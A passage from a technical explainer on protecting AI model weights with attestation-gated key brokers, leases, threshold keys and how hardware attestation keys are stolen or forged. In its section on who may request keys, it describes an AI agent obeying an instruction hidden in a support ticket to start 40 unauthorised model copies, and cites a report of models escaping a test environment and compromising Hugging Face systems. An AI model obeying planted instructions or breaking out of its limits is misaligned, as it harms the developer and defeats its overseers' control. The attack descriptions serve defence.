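| 4 | The report data equal the broker's own calculation of $r_B$ | Substitute a different transport key, model or type of message |
| 5 | Debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough | Read protected memory through the debugging interface or a known flaw |
| 6 | The measurements are on the approved list | Run a program that writes the weights to disk |
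| 7 | Every GPU's evidence passes | Attach a GPU whose memory the operator can read |
| 8 | Someone with the right to do so has authorised the request | Start any number of approved machines |
| 9 | The log contains an entry for the release | Obtain a key without leaving a record |

The broker should mark the nonce as used before it runs the other checks. If it waited until they had passed, two copies of one message could arrive at two of its servers and both succeed. Marking it first lets anyone who learns $N$ use it up with a junk message, but the machine can then request another. The broker should also log the release before making it. A crash between the two steps then leaves a record of a release that never happened, which is better than a release with no record.

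### Old requests, swapped keys and clones

If the operator records Monday's evidence and sends it again on Friday, the request fails at the first check because the nonce is no longer open. A broker without nonces would answer, but it would seal the key to Monday's $pk$. An attacker who had stolen Monday's $sk$ could open that reply, but they could also open the one the broker sent on Monday, so the replay would give them only what had changed since. For example, if the developer discovered the theft and re-encrypted the weights with a new data key on Wednesday, the replay would give the attacker the new key.

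If the evidence did not cover the transport key $pk$, the operator could steal the weights more easily by substituting that key. It would let an approved machine produce genuine evidence, replace $pk$ in the message with a key of its own, and receive $k$ sealed to that key. Because the signed hash includes $pk$, the report data do not match the substituted key, and the broker refuses the request.

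A clone is harder to stop. If the operator launches a second virtual machine from the same image, that machine generates its own key pair, answers its own challenge and passes every check on the evidence. It is an approved machine, so the broker can refuse it only by limiting how many machines may hold the key. A migrated copy of a running machine has the original's $sk$, so it can open the original's reply without sending a request that the broker could refuse.

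### How existing brokers divide the work

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods (small groups of containers) in protected virtual machines. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses it in a reference design for companies that want to run other people's models on their own servers. When a pod needs a key, an attestation agent inside its virtual machine starts a handshake with an external Key Broker Service. The handshake has the same four parts as message B: request, challenge, attestation and response. The agent's evidence covers the broker's nonce and a temporary public key, and the broker encrypts the response with that key. The server's administrators hold the encrypted model but never see $k$. They can still refuse to run the pod, and a bug in the serving program can leak the weights.

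Nvidia has a separate design for whole virtual machines, and its *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party can do. The model provider decides which measurements to approve. A key-release authority holds the reference values, applies the policy and audits the releases. The platform operator runs the hardware but receives neither keys nor readable weights, and the customer decides what data goes in and where the output goes. The parties can agree on measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading all of each other's source code, although Nvidia says sensitive deployments may still call for a source review or an outside audit.

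The broker must also identify which program on a machine is making the request. Confidential AI, a company that sells protected hosting, protects an entire Kubernetes server at once, so the launch measurement covers the server's base software but none of the containers that start later. Its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two pods on one server therefore produce the same attestation, and a broker that relied on it would give either pod the other's secrets. The company's design ties the release to a container image and its startup arguments. A pod with the right image but the wrong arguments gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. This was awkward to build because the containers that fetch secrets start before the container whose identity matters.

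Amazon's Key Management Service decrypts data for Nitro Enclaves without first sending a challenge. The enclave sends an ordinary decryption request with its attestation document, which contains a public key. If the measurements in the document meet the conditions in the decryption key's policy, the service returns the result encrypted for that public key. Without a challenge, this encryption provides most of the protection against reuse of a recorded document. The arrangement also requires more trust in one company, because Amazon makes the Nitro hardware, signs its certificates and runs the key service. It therefore gives a developer a lot of protection against its customer's administrators but very little against Amazon.

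### The Weight Custody Manifest

These designs leave the parties to agree on a release policy themselves. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an attempt to standardise that policy. It is still a developer preview, with a specification, a Python toolkit and a test suite. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says WCM protects the model from the customer, whereas ordinary confidential AI protects the customer.

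Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists both the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that the broker must require. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. The builder can also link it to a separate signature that shows where the model file came from.

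The exchange follows the steps above, with a single-use challenge, GPU evidence where the policy requires it, and a model key sealed to a temporary transport key. The broker also stores in advance the identity of the manifest that the real builder and custodian agreed on, and ignores any policy that the requester supplies. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest that approves their own software, sign it with two new keys, and send it with the request, and both signatures would be valid.

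In a demonstration by Siddique, the broker released a placeholder key to a request with an approved measurement and refused a second request with a changed measurement. The broker and the serving software ran in one ordinary Python process, and the evidence was synthetic. The demonstration tests the decision rule but not the hardware, and it omits the sealed delivery of the key.

The 91 conformance cases have similar limits. According to Help Net Security, the suite has 32 cases at its first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and the records that link a modified model to its original. All 91 passed, but they use synthetic certificate roots and omit the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a reference self-test rather than an independent certification.

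OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. If so, the protocol works with real attestation evidence from all three makers. However, these are the company's own results, and a successful run is weak evidence of how the system behaves under attack. OPAQUE also reported that two independent builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948 files. That helps outsiders check that the published code produces the distributed program, but it provides no evidence about the hardware.

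A manifest also cannot make the approved software safe. Siddique points out that a serving program with a function that exports the weights still has that function after it passes attestation. A manifest cannot prevent forgery with a stolen attestation key either.

### Who is allowed to ask

The evidence shows the broker what kind of machine is requesting the weights, but whether that machine should receive them depends on contracts, budgets and people, and the chip has no information about these. For example, a customer whose licence expired last week still has the same processors and approved software.

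Suppose a provider lets an AI agent manage its servers and gives the agent valid credentials for requesting keys. A support ticket contains a hidden instruction to start 40 more copies of the model at another site, and the agent follows it. All 40 machines run approved software on genuine hardware, and the agent's signature on every request is valid, but nobody with the authority to approve the copies wanted them.

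Better credentials do not solve this. *AIP* (2026), a draft protocol for the identity of AI agents, lets an agent show which person authorised it and what capabilities it holds. The draft explicitly excludes prompt injection from its scope, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent may also exceed its permissions without an outside attacker. In announcing a record format called TRACE, OPAQUE (2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models in that position could use any broker credentials they found.

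The broker can instead limit what a credential allows. An agent might be free to replace a failed machine within an existing quota, while a larger quota, a new site or a new software image would need signatures from people. Each approver $j$ could sign

$$a_j = \mathrm{Sign}_j(\text{D},\ \text{image},\ \text{site},\ \text{maximum number of instances},\ \text{expiry date})$$

and the broker would require, say, two valid signatures out of three. The signature has to cover every one of these details. If it covered only D, the agent could obtain approval for one machine and reuse it for 40. Approving a quota in advance also means that nobody has to wake two people at night because a server has restarted.

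If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each approver, independently of the others, the chance of compromising at least two of the three is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

The three approvers' independence is doubtful in practice. If they all use the same dashboard to see what they are signing, an attacker who can alter the dashboard gets all three signatures.

To limit live instances, the broker must count the machines that currently hold the key. All its servers must share one count. Otherwise, two servers that each count 19 machines under a limit of 20 could each admit another. A machine that crashes can't report that it has stopped, so the broker keeps counting it until its entry expires. Suppose 18 machines are running under a limit of 20 when a power cut restarts them all. The broker still counts the 18 old instances, so it admits only two of the new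 ones, and the other 16 have to wait until the old entries expire. The broker also counts only the releases it makes, so if the approved software can pass $k$ to another machine, more machines can hold the key than the limit allows.

Logs help people find the requests that these rules should have stopped. Each entry should contain the time, D, the transport key, the measurements, the processor, the credential used, the approvals and the decision, and refusals should go in too. The broker can link the entries with a hash:

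$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

When each entry includes the hash of the previous one, changing an old entry changes every later hash. The broker's administrator could still rewrite the whole chain, so someone outside the organisation has to keep regular copies of the latest hash.

When an agent requests the weights, investigators also want to know why. TRACE records what software ran, which policies applied and which tools the agent used. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for preserving records of agents' conversations, warns that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. The log should therefore include what the agent read and which tools it called. Even a perfect log reveals a theft only afterwards, when someone else may already have the weights.

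### Leases and revocation

A lease makes permission to use the weights temporary. Under WCM, the protected software must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving and wipe its key. Renewal should involve a new nonce and new evidence, because a signature with $sk$ alone would show that the request comes from the same key holder, but not that its firmware is still acceptable.

If a lease lasts $T$ minutes and the machine renews it every $R$ minutes, the machine can keep serving for between $T - R$ and $T$ minutes after the broker withdraws its permission. A broker outage shorter than $T - R$ never stops a machine. With a 60-minute lease and renewal every 30 minutes, revocation takes between 30 and 60 minutes, and customers do not notice an outage of up to half an hour. With a five-minute lease and renewal every minute, revocation takes at most five minutes, but an outage only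 slightly longer than four minutes can stop some of the machines. A hospital that depended on the model might reasonably refuse such a short lease. Leases also let the developer switch off a paying customer's system, so the contract should say when the developer may do that.

The software needs a clock that the host cannot stop or turn back, or the operator could keep using an expired lease. It must also erase both $k$ and the decrypted weights in GPU memory. Siddique notes that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the program has erased the key from memory, and the same applies to the weights.

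Renewal can expose a copied machine. At each renewal, the broker issues a random, single-use token that the machine must present next time. If two copies share a token, the first to renew receives a new one, and the second then presents the used token. The broker cannot determine which is the original, so it should revoke both. The method fails if the operator alters the second copy to ignore the lease and never renew, but this requires breaking into the protected memory.

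All of this depends on the measured software complying, because $k$ itself never expires. Anyone who keeps $k$ and $C$ can still decrypt the weights ten years later. Revocation therefore stops the broker from issuing more keys and instructs compliant software to erase the ones it has. Encrypting each customer's copy with its own data key limits the damage from a stolen $k$, which then opens only that customer's file. Separate keys don't help once someone has copied the decrypted weights.

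An attacker who controls the serving program can copy the weights long before a one-hour lease runs out, because a 140-gigabyte model takes under two minutes to cross a network link of ten gigabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit per second would extend the transfer to 13 days. But on a customer's premises, the customer, whom the lease is meant to restrain, usually controls the network equipment. The limit therefore helps much less against a dishonest operator than against outside intruders.

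After that, the developer has no technical way to recall the copy. Microsoft and Nvidia say that anyone who holds the weights of a deliberately published model can remove its safety behaviour, and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The same applies to stolen weights. Keeping the weights secure also doesn't prevent imitation through the ordinary service. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an internet draft about controlling the release of sensitive model information, acknowledges that someone with legitimate access to a model's answers may still train another model on them.

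### Who holds the master key

In Nvidia's design for virtual machines, the key-release authority configures the hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys without letting them out. Under WCM, the custodian runs the release service. With Amazon's service, the master key stays in Amazon's HSMs and the account holder writes the policy. The developer can act as its own key-release authority, but its customers then depend on it to stay available. If the customer takes that role, it can approve its own requests, which removes the protection against the customer.

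Someone who steals $k$ can decrypt only one file, but someone who steals $K$ and the broker's database can recover every data key stored under $K$ and decrypt every model whose file $C$ they have or can get. They need no evidence, approval or lease, and nothing appears in the broker's log. Customers keep these files on their own disks and in backups, so a thief may have collected them for years. Replacing $K$ afterwards does not help, because the old key still opens the old database entries. The developer has to re-encrypt the weights with new data keys and have every old file deleted, but it cannot verify the deletion. Using a different master key for each model at least keeps the theft of one key from exposing them all.

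An HSM makes $K$ hard to copy, but an administrator who controls the release policy can still obtain $k$ by adding their own program to the approved measurements and sending an ordinary request. Nvidia lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not cover. WCM makes this attack harder by requiring both the builder and the custodian to sign a new manifest, but that adds little protection if one administrator can change which manifest the broker accepts. Attesting the serving machines does not protect against such insiders, so developers also need ordinary security controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against insiders and organised cybercrime, intended for organisations to implement within six to 12 months.

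Confidential AI runs its broker in a protected virtual machine, which keeps the cloud's administrators out of the broker's memory. Such a broker still has to get its secrets from somewhere after a restart. A second broker that supplied them would have the same problem, so the chain has to end with an HSM or with people who each hold part of a key.

Secret sharing is the usual way to split a key among people. For a two-out-of-three split, the dealer hides the secret as the starting value of a random straight line and gives each person one point on it, with all arithmetic modulo a prime. Suppose the secret is 7, the slope is 3 and the prime is 11:

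$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \bmod 11 \qquad\qquad f(1) = 10,\quad f(2) = 2,\quad f(3) = 5$$

The second and third people can compare their points, find that the slope is $5 - 2 = 3$, and work back to $f(0) = 2 - 2 \times 3 = -4$, which is 7 modulo 11. Either person alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits some line through that person's point. A real key uses a prime of around 256 bits.

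Threshold decryption gives stronger protection than the approvals described earlier, where one broker holds the whole key and counts signatures before using it. Whoever takes over that broker can skip the count. In threshold decryption, each holder uses a share to compute part of the result, and nobody ever assembles $K$. DIDComm, a general messaging protocol, therefore treats it as a different operation from release after several approvals. Three organisations could each independently check the machine's evidence before contributing, so an attacker would have to deceive or take over two of them. Polygon, a blockchain company, uses a related arrangement for its customers' wallet keys, in which independent organisations operate the key policies and the hash of the protected software is public.

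Splitting the key also creates a risk of losing it. If two of the three shares are lost, nobody can open any entry in the broker's database, and running machines stop for good at their next restart. The developer then has to re-encrypt the weights from its own copy and distribute new files to every customer.

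## Custody and theft of attestation keys

A developer can choose who guards the broker's master key but not who guards the attestation keys, because chip makers put those into processors that anyone can buy. Someone who copies one attestation key can sign evidence for an unprotected machine, and the broker may then send that machine the key to the weights.

### Who holds each key

An AMD server processor leaves the factory with a 32-byte secret, the root seed, stored in its fuses, which are tiny switches that can change only once. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how, at each start, boot code built into the chip reads the seed, derives another secret from it, and passes on only the derived secret. The chip's security processor obtains the attestation key from that secret. AMD certifies the matching public key, and further certificates link it to AMD's root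 key, which the bank already trusts.

Intel's chain has an extra link. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) explains that a small program signed by Intel holds a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) on each processor. The PCK certifies the attestation key, which belongs to another Intel program, and the attestation key signs the evidence. On an Nvidia GPU, the device identity key has the same role as the PCK.

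The bank might leave all of these signature checks to Trust Authority, an online Intel service that checks TDX evidence and forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia's service. Nvidia's service returns a signed token, which Intel's service checks and includes in its answer. A bank that relies on this answer also relies on both services' signing keys.

| Link in the chain | Example | Who holds it | What a thief could do with a copy |
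|---|---|---|---|
| Root secret | AMD's root seed | The processor, and possibly its maker | Derive that chip's attestation keys |
| Certification key | Intel's PCK, Nvidia's device identity key | The processor or GPU | Vouch for attestation keys that the thief made |
| Attestation key | AMD's VCEK | The processor | Sign any evidence in that chip's name |
| Maker's certificate authority | AMD's and Intel's root keys | The maker | Certify chips that do not exist |
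| Verification service's key | The key behind Intel Trust Authority | The company that runs the service | Sign favourable results without any evidence |

If chipmakers keep copies of root secrets, a government could order them to hand the copies over. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at Ritual, a company building a network on TEEs, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep copies, but calls the argument speculative. AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of firmware versions, and keeping a chip's seed would be the simplest way to do that after the chip has left the factory. The essay also notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and bar recipients from disclosing the demand. Those letters cover only limited kinds of customer records, so the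 government would probably need a different legal order to demand chip keys.

### How the firmware version enters the key

AMD's older protected virtual machines used one permanent signing key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then sign reports that claimed the newest version. AMD redesigned the chain for SEV-SNP so that each version has its own key. With $s_{255}$ as the root seed, the boot code computes

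$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

until it reaches the number $v$ of the installed version. For version 20 it hashes the seed 235 times, gives the firmware a secret derived from $s_{20}$, and blocks access to the root seed until the next start.

A thief who breaks into version 20 can compute the secrets for version 19 and below by hashing further, but cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 21. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 21 and verifiers refuse anything older, the stolen secret becomes useless. The chip repeats this procedure for three layers of software: the bootloader, the security firmware and the processor's microcode (its lowest-level updatable instructions).

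The scheme depends on nobody ever reading the root seed. Anyone who has it can compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not released yet.

### Each key needs an earlier one

Somebody has to put the first secret into the chip. If the factory generates the secret outside the chip, it can encrypt the secret for the transfer, but the chip then needs a decryption key, which somebody must have installed earlier. Birkholz and colleagues call this a recursive problem. In practice, the recursion ends with physical protection, which ranges from a guarded area inside the silicon to a factory with locked doors.

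A chip can also generate its own key pair, so that the private key never leaves the chip. The maker must then ensure that each public key it certifies came from one of its chips. Otherwise an attacker could submit their own public key and receive a genuine certificate for it.

The bank has the same problem because it checks certificates against a stored list of root keys, and anyone who can add a key to that list can make false evidence pass. The software that delivered the list was also signed, and the bank checked that signature with an earlier key.

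The security company CENSUS tested Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 attestation on Google's cloud. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but outsiders could not independently verify the firmware that attestation depends on, and the way the evidence is signed concentrated trust in the vendors. The bank therefore ultimately has to trust the hardware maker.

### What a fresh answer proves

Suppose a thief has a valid attestation key and runs an ordinary server. When the bank sends the nonce $N$, the thief writes a report containing $N$, the approved measurements and the digest D, signs it, and returns it within a second. The bank can conclude only that somebody who holds the private key signed the report after the bank sent $N$, not that the report is true or that a protected machine exists.

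The other safeguards in the signed data fail for the same reason. The purpose label, the instance's public key, the value that ties evidence to a connection and the hashes of GPU reports all depend on measured software filling them in correctly, but a thief with the attestation key can sign any values they choose. In message B, the thief includes their own public key, and the broker seals the data key to it.

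Checks that don't rely on the chip's signature still work after an attestation key is stolen. The thief would also need the broker's credentials and any approvals that people have to sign, and a broker with a list of permitted processors would refuse a key from any other chip. Without such a list, the thief can use a key from a server bought second-hand, so guards at the provider's data centre can't prevent the attack.

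### Attacks with physical access

Server processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but most do so deterministically, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers was stronger, but Intel gave it up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Several groups have since shown what a person with access to the memory modules can do.

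| Attack | Platforms | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | What they forged or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to the memory modules, or in some cases software alone | About $10 | Access to protected memory | Attestation reports for altered virtual machines |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | A device between processor and memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory while the machine runs | The check at startup that stops BadRAM |
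| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A device between processor and memory | Under $1,000 | A signing key in Intel's attestation chain | SGX evidence |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | A device between processor and memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel PCK, and on AMD a key belonging to a program in the virtual machine | SGX and TDX evidence, and the check on Nvidia GPUs |

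SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current servers use DDR5.

WireTap took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. With the stolen key, the researchers joined the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX, and received the seed that its members share. Secret Network was acting as a key broker and released the seed to a machine that had presented false evidence.

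TEE.fail extended the attack to current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They needed to observe only one signing operation on a machine with all of Intel's updates. The essay reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that the researchers forged TDX evidence with nonsensical measurements. Intel's checking procedure still gave the evidence its highest status, "UpToDate". A verifier would have rejected those measurements, but the thief could have copied the approved ones instead.

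On AMD hardware, the researchers took only a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine. They did not take AMD's attestation key, so they could not forge AMD evidence. However, the same kind of access could expose the private key that identifies an instance, or the TLS key whose theft permits a relay. In another demonstration, on Intel hardware, they took a private key from a genuine Secret Network program and used it to obtain the network's master key. They did not need the attestation keys, so valid evidence would not have protected the secrets in that machine.

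The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is weak reassurance, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one and the victim has little reason to investigate.

### Borrowed GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU, by presenting another computer's GPU evidence as their own, together with forged TDX evidence. When they tested this on Phala's dstack, a data analysis tool and a chat interface for a language model both passed the check while running with no TEE protection.

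Deriving each GPU's nonce from the virtual machine's public key would not stop a thief who has the processor's attestation key. That method relies on measured software, which the thief does not need to run if they can forge the processor's report. The thief can compute the right nonces, have a distant GPU answer them, and put the hashes of that GPU's reports into the forged evidence. To prevent this, the GPU would have to confirm which processor it is attached to without relying on that processor's attestation key.

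For message A, the provider could run any model on unprotected GPUs and read every prompt. For message B, the operator could receive the weights in ordinary memory and copy them.

### The makers' threat models

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the attack reaches its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, and repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how the processor encrypts memory. According to The Hacker News, AMD said it planned no mitigation because it also treats physical attacks as out of scope. Nvidia said publicly that physical controls, together with controls such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The researchers forged TDX evidence, however, so reducing that risk depends mostly on the physical controls.

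Chipmakers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks when a large cloud company runs the machines. Someone would have to bring equipment past guards, attach it to a working server and retrieve the data, and everyone who helped could expose the plan. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that customers are assured of protection even after an attacker has completely compromised the operating system. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail do not contradict that assurance, because each needs a device inside the server. BadRAM did contradict it on machines where software alone could carry out the attack.

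But the exclusion assumes that the processor is in a guarded building, and the evidence doesn't show where it is. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip also accepts one on an attacker's workbench. When a developer sends its weights to a customer's own data centre, the TEE is supposed to keep the customer out, but the customer controls the building. Developers who rely on the TEE there need protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD have expressly declined to promise.

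AMD sometimes releases patches against physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published on 11 August, concerns an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD considers the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but released fixes for four families of server processor as an additional layer of defence. In the document, AMD does not give the cost of the attack or say whether the researchers took a key.

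### Why a missing CVE number says little

Intel's announcement about TEE.fail has no CVE number, and neither does AMD's August bulletin. Chip makers usually assign the numbers for their own products. If a maker decides that an attack doesn't break any protection it promised, it may not assign one, no matter how much the attacker gains. BadRAM received one, CVE-2024-21944, perhaps because some versions of the attack require only software.

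Companies use automated scanners that look for CVE numbers. TEE.fail has none, so a server exposed to it can pass such a scan. A policy of replacing machines with unpatched vulnerabilities would never apply to that server either.

A severity score can also understate the danger of an attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives a flaw known as Fabricked a score of 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower because the attacker needs administrator rights, but in confidential computing the attacker to worry about is the operator, who already has those rights. AMD also scored the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality, although researchers showed that a malicious host could decrypt a virtual machine's memory. A bank should therefore ask what an attack lets the operator forge or read, and use the score only to decide which bulletin to open first.

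### Attacks through firmware

Researchers at ETH Zurich reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025 and published it in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack needs no physical access and no code inside the victim's virtual machine, and it worked every time. The attacker must control the server's startup firmware, as cloud providers normally do, and can then read and change protected memory and make a malicious image pass as a trusted one in an attestation report. The researchers confirmed the attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD's fixes also cover the two previous generations.

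Control of the memory was enough for this forgery, so the attacker did not need to copy the attestation key. Recovery is easier than after a key theft because the attacker needs a vulnerable machine for each forgery, and an update removes the vulnerability.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2024-56161, let a local administrator load malicious microcode because the processor did not properly check the microcode's signature. AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and says a protected virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is active.

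Shen and Qin's attack went further because it extracted the root seed itself. They tested it on AMD's EPYC 7413, a processor from Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a server's remote management system can provide without anyone opening the case. MilanLaunchy first uses old firmware to run the attacker's code on the security processor, and BadFuse then extracts the seed. The attacker can afterwards sign reports for any firmware version as if they came from that chip. Shen and Qin say they have published code for the complete attack.

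AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first stage a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD answered that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses an already disclosed flaw.

Current firmware blocks the first stage, as AMD says, but the operator chooses which firmware to install and can restore the old version, take the seed, and reinstall the current one. AMD's 2021 mitigation relied on attestation to show verifiers that a machine was running old firmware, and a stolen root seed defeats that check. AMD's answer, as Shen and Qin report it, does not address this sequence.

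The result comes from a preprint and covers only Milan. Most of the proposed remedies would change the boot code or the fuse controller, and AMD cannot replace the boot code in chips it has already sold. A key broker that protects valuable weights therefore has good reason to refuse Milan processors. It can recognise them because AMD's certificates include the product line, and a seed from a Milan chip does not produce keys for a newer one.

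### False certificates and stolen service keys

An attacker who can trick a chip's maker into certifying a false key doesn't need to steal the chip's private key. The closest recent example is a flaw in AMD's version of the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that also signs attestations. According to TechSpot, the flaw, CVE-2026-6726, could let an attacker recover credentials from a certificate authority and possibly falsify TPM keys. A related flaw, CVE-2026-6727, could let an attacker falsify attestation keys by measuring how long the module takes to decrypt data. Exploiting either flaw requires privileged access to the machine, and neither concerns the keys that sign SEV-SNP reports.

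A false certificate would be harder to spot than a stolen chip key because it need not match any processor that anyone owns, so no honest machine would use the same key. The maker could publish every certificate it issues in a public log, as web certificate authorities do, and compare the log with its production records.

Verification services also hold keys that can be stolen. In 2023, attackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's checks made it work for business accounts too. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key.

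That theft did not involve attestation, but attestation services also report their conclusions in signed tokens. A thief with such a service's signing key could forge a favourable result for any machine, including a fresh nonce, without a chip or any evidence. This would also affect more systems than the theft of a chip key, because one service may cover processors from several makers and customers of many providers.

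### Recovering through new keys

After a firmware flaw, the maker can move honest machines to keys that the thief cannot compute:

1. The maker releases fixed firmware with a higher version number.
2. Operators install it, and each chip derives a new attestation key.
3. The maker certifies the new public keys.
4. Verifiers raise the lowest version they accept, which makes the old keys worthless.

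The final step, raising the minimum firmware version that verifiers accept, often comes late. AMD released its Fabricked fixes for the main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025 but didn't publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026. The bulletin lists the minimum security firmware versions that verifiers should require: 29 on EPYC 7003 processors, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 on the 9005 series. A bank that followed only public bulletins had no reason to raise its minimums until April, about four months after the last of these fixes came out. Withholding the bulletin gave operators time to install the update, and a verifier that raises its minimum too soon rejects uncompromised machines that haven't been updated yet.

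Some fixes leave the key unchanged. In the August 2026 bulletin, AMD notes that the Milan update did not change the bootloader's version number, and points to a bit in the attestation report that shows whether the fix is present. An uncompromised chip will report this bit correctly, but a thief who already holds the key can sign a false report with the bit set. If the maker suspects that someone has stolen keys, it should raise the version number so that the chips derive new ones.

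Issuing new keys doesn't fix a physical weakness, because the attacker can attach the same device again and take the new key. An update that changes the key helps only if the thief has lost access to the machine. If the thief has stolen a root seed, the update doesn't help even then, because they can derive each new key once they know the version number.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel machines can also recover through a factory reset of SGX, which gives the platform a new identity. If the machine's owner has signed a statement about the old identity, that statement then no longer applies, and a forged report under that identity fails. This protects only verifiers that require such a statement.

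### Revocation and its delay

The maker can also revoke the certificate of a stolen key by adding it to a public list. Birkholz and colleagues make verifiers and relying parties responsible for checking the whole certificate path against such lists. The thief can keep using the key for up to

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{publish}} + t_{\text{list}} + t_{\text{result}}$$

The time a thief has to use a stolen attestation key is the sum of the time until someone notices the theft, the time until the maker publishes the revocation, the maximum age of the revocation list that the verifier accepts, and the lifetime of a result that the verifier has already signed. If detection takes 30 days, publication takes two days, the verifier updates its list weekly, and results last an hour, the thief has about 39 days.

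Downloading the revocation list every day cuts six days from the time a stolen key is still accepted after it is revoked and adds little overhead, whereas shortening the lifetime of results cuts at most an hour. The verifier should download the list itself, because an operator who is allowed to supply it with the evidence can keep sending an old copy until that copy expires.

After a revocation, the bank can review what it sent during those weeks, but the broker cannot recall a key it has already released.

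TEE.fail exposed a weakness that affects whole generations of processors, but manufacturers revoke attestation keys individually. Revoking every affected key would shut down honest services around the world. A manufacturer will therefore probably revoke only the keys it knows are stolen, so a thief who keeps the theft secret can continue to use the key.

### Noticing a copied key

A copied key produces the same valid signatures as the original, so a verifier has to look for contradictions in the key's use. One chip ID might appear in two countries within a minute, or with firmware version 29 in the morning and 27 in the afternoon. A provider might also present a chip that belongs to another company.

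A careful thief can avoid most of these signs. Someone who wants model weights needs to use the key only once, and can copy the firmware version from the genuine machine. A thief who owns the genuine machine can switch it off, so nobody sees two machines using one key. One of Shen and Qin's two methods would have the same effect, because it permanently changes the seed in the chip, and the original would no longer produce evidence that matches AMD's certificates.

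Each verifier also sees only its own traffic, so it can miss a copy if the honest machine sends its evidence to one service and the thief approaches another. If verifiers shared a record of chip IDs, they would catch more copies, but they could also track each provider's machines. If a provider signs with AMD's VLEK, which hides the chip ID, verifiers cannot detect copies this way.

The verifier could keep a history for each chip and ask for an explanation when something changes, as a bank questions an unusual card payment. This raises the risk for the thief, but servers also move, restart and change owners for ordinary reasons, so the verifier has to expect false alarms.

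### Using several verifiers

The bank could ask several independent services to appraise the same evidence. How the bank combines their answers determines whether each service is another party it has to trust.

Suppose each service has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that someone has stolen the chip's attestation key, which deceives every service at once. If $n$ services must all approve, the chance that the bank could receive a false approval is

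$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.02^n$$

| Rule | Chance of a false approval |
|---|---|
| One service | 3.0% |
| Two services must agree | 1.04% |
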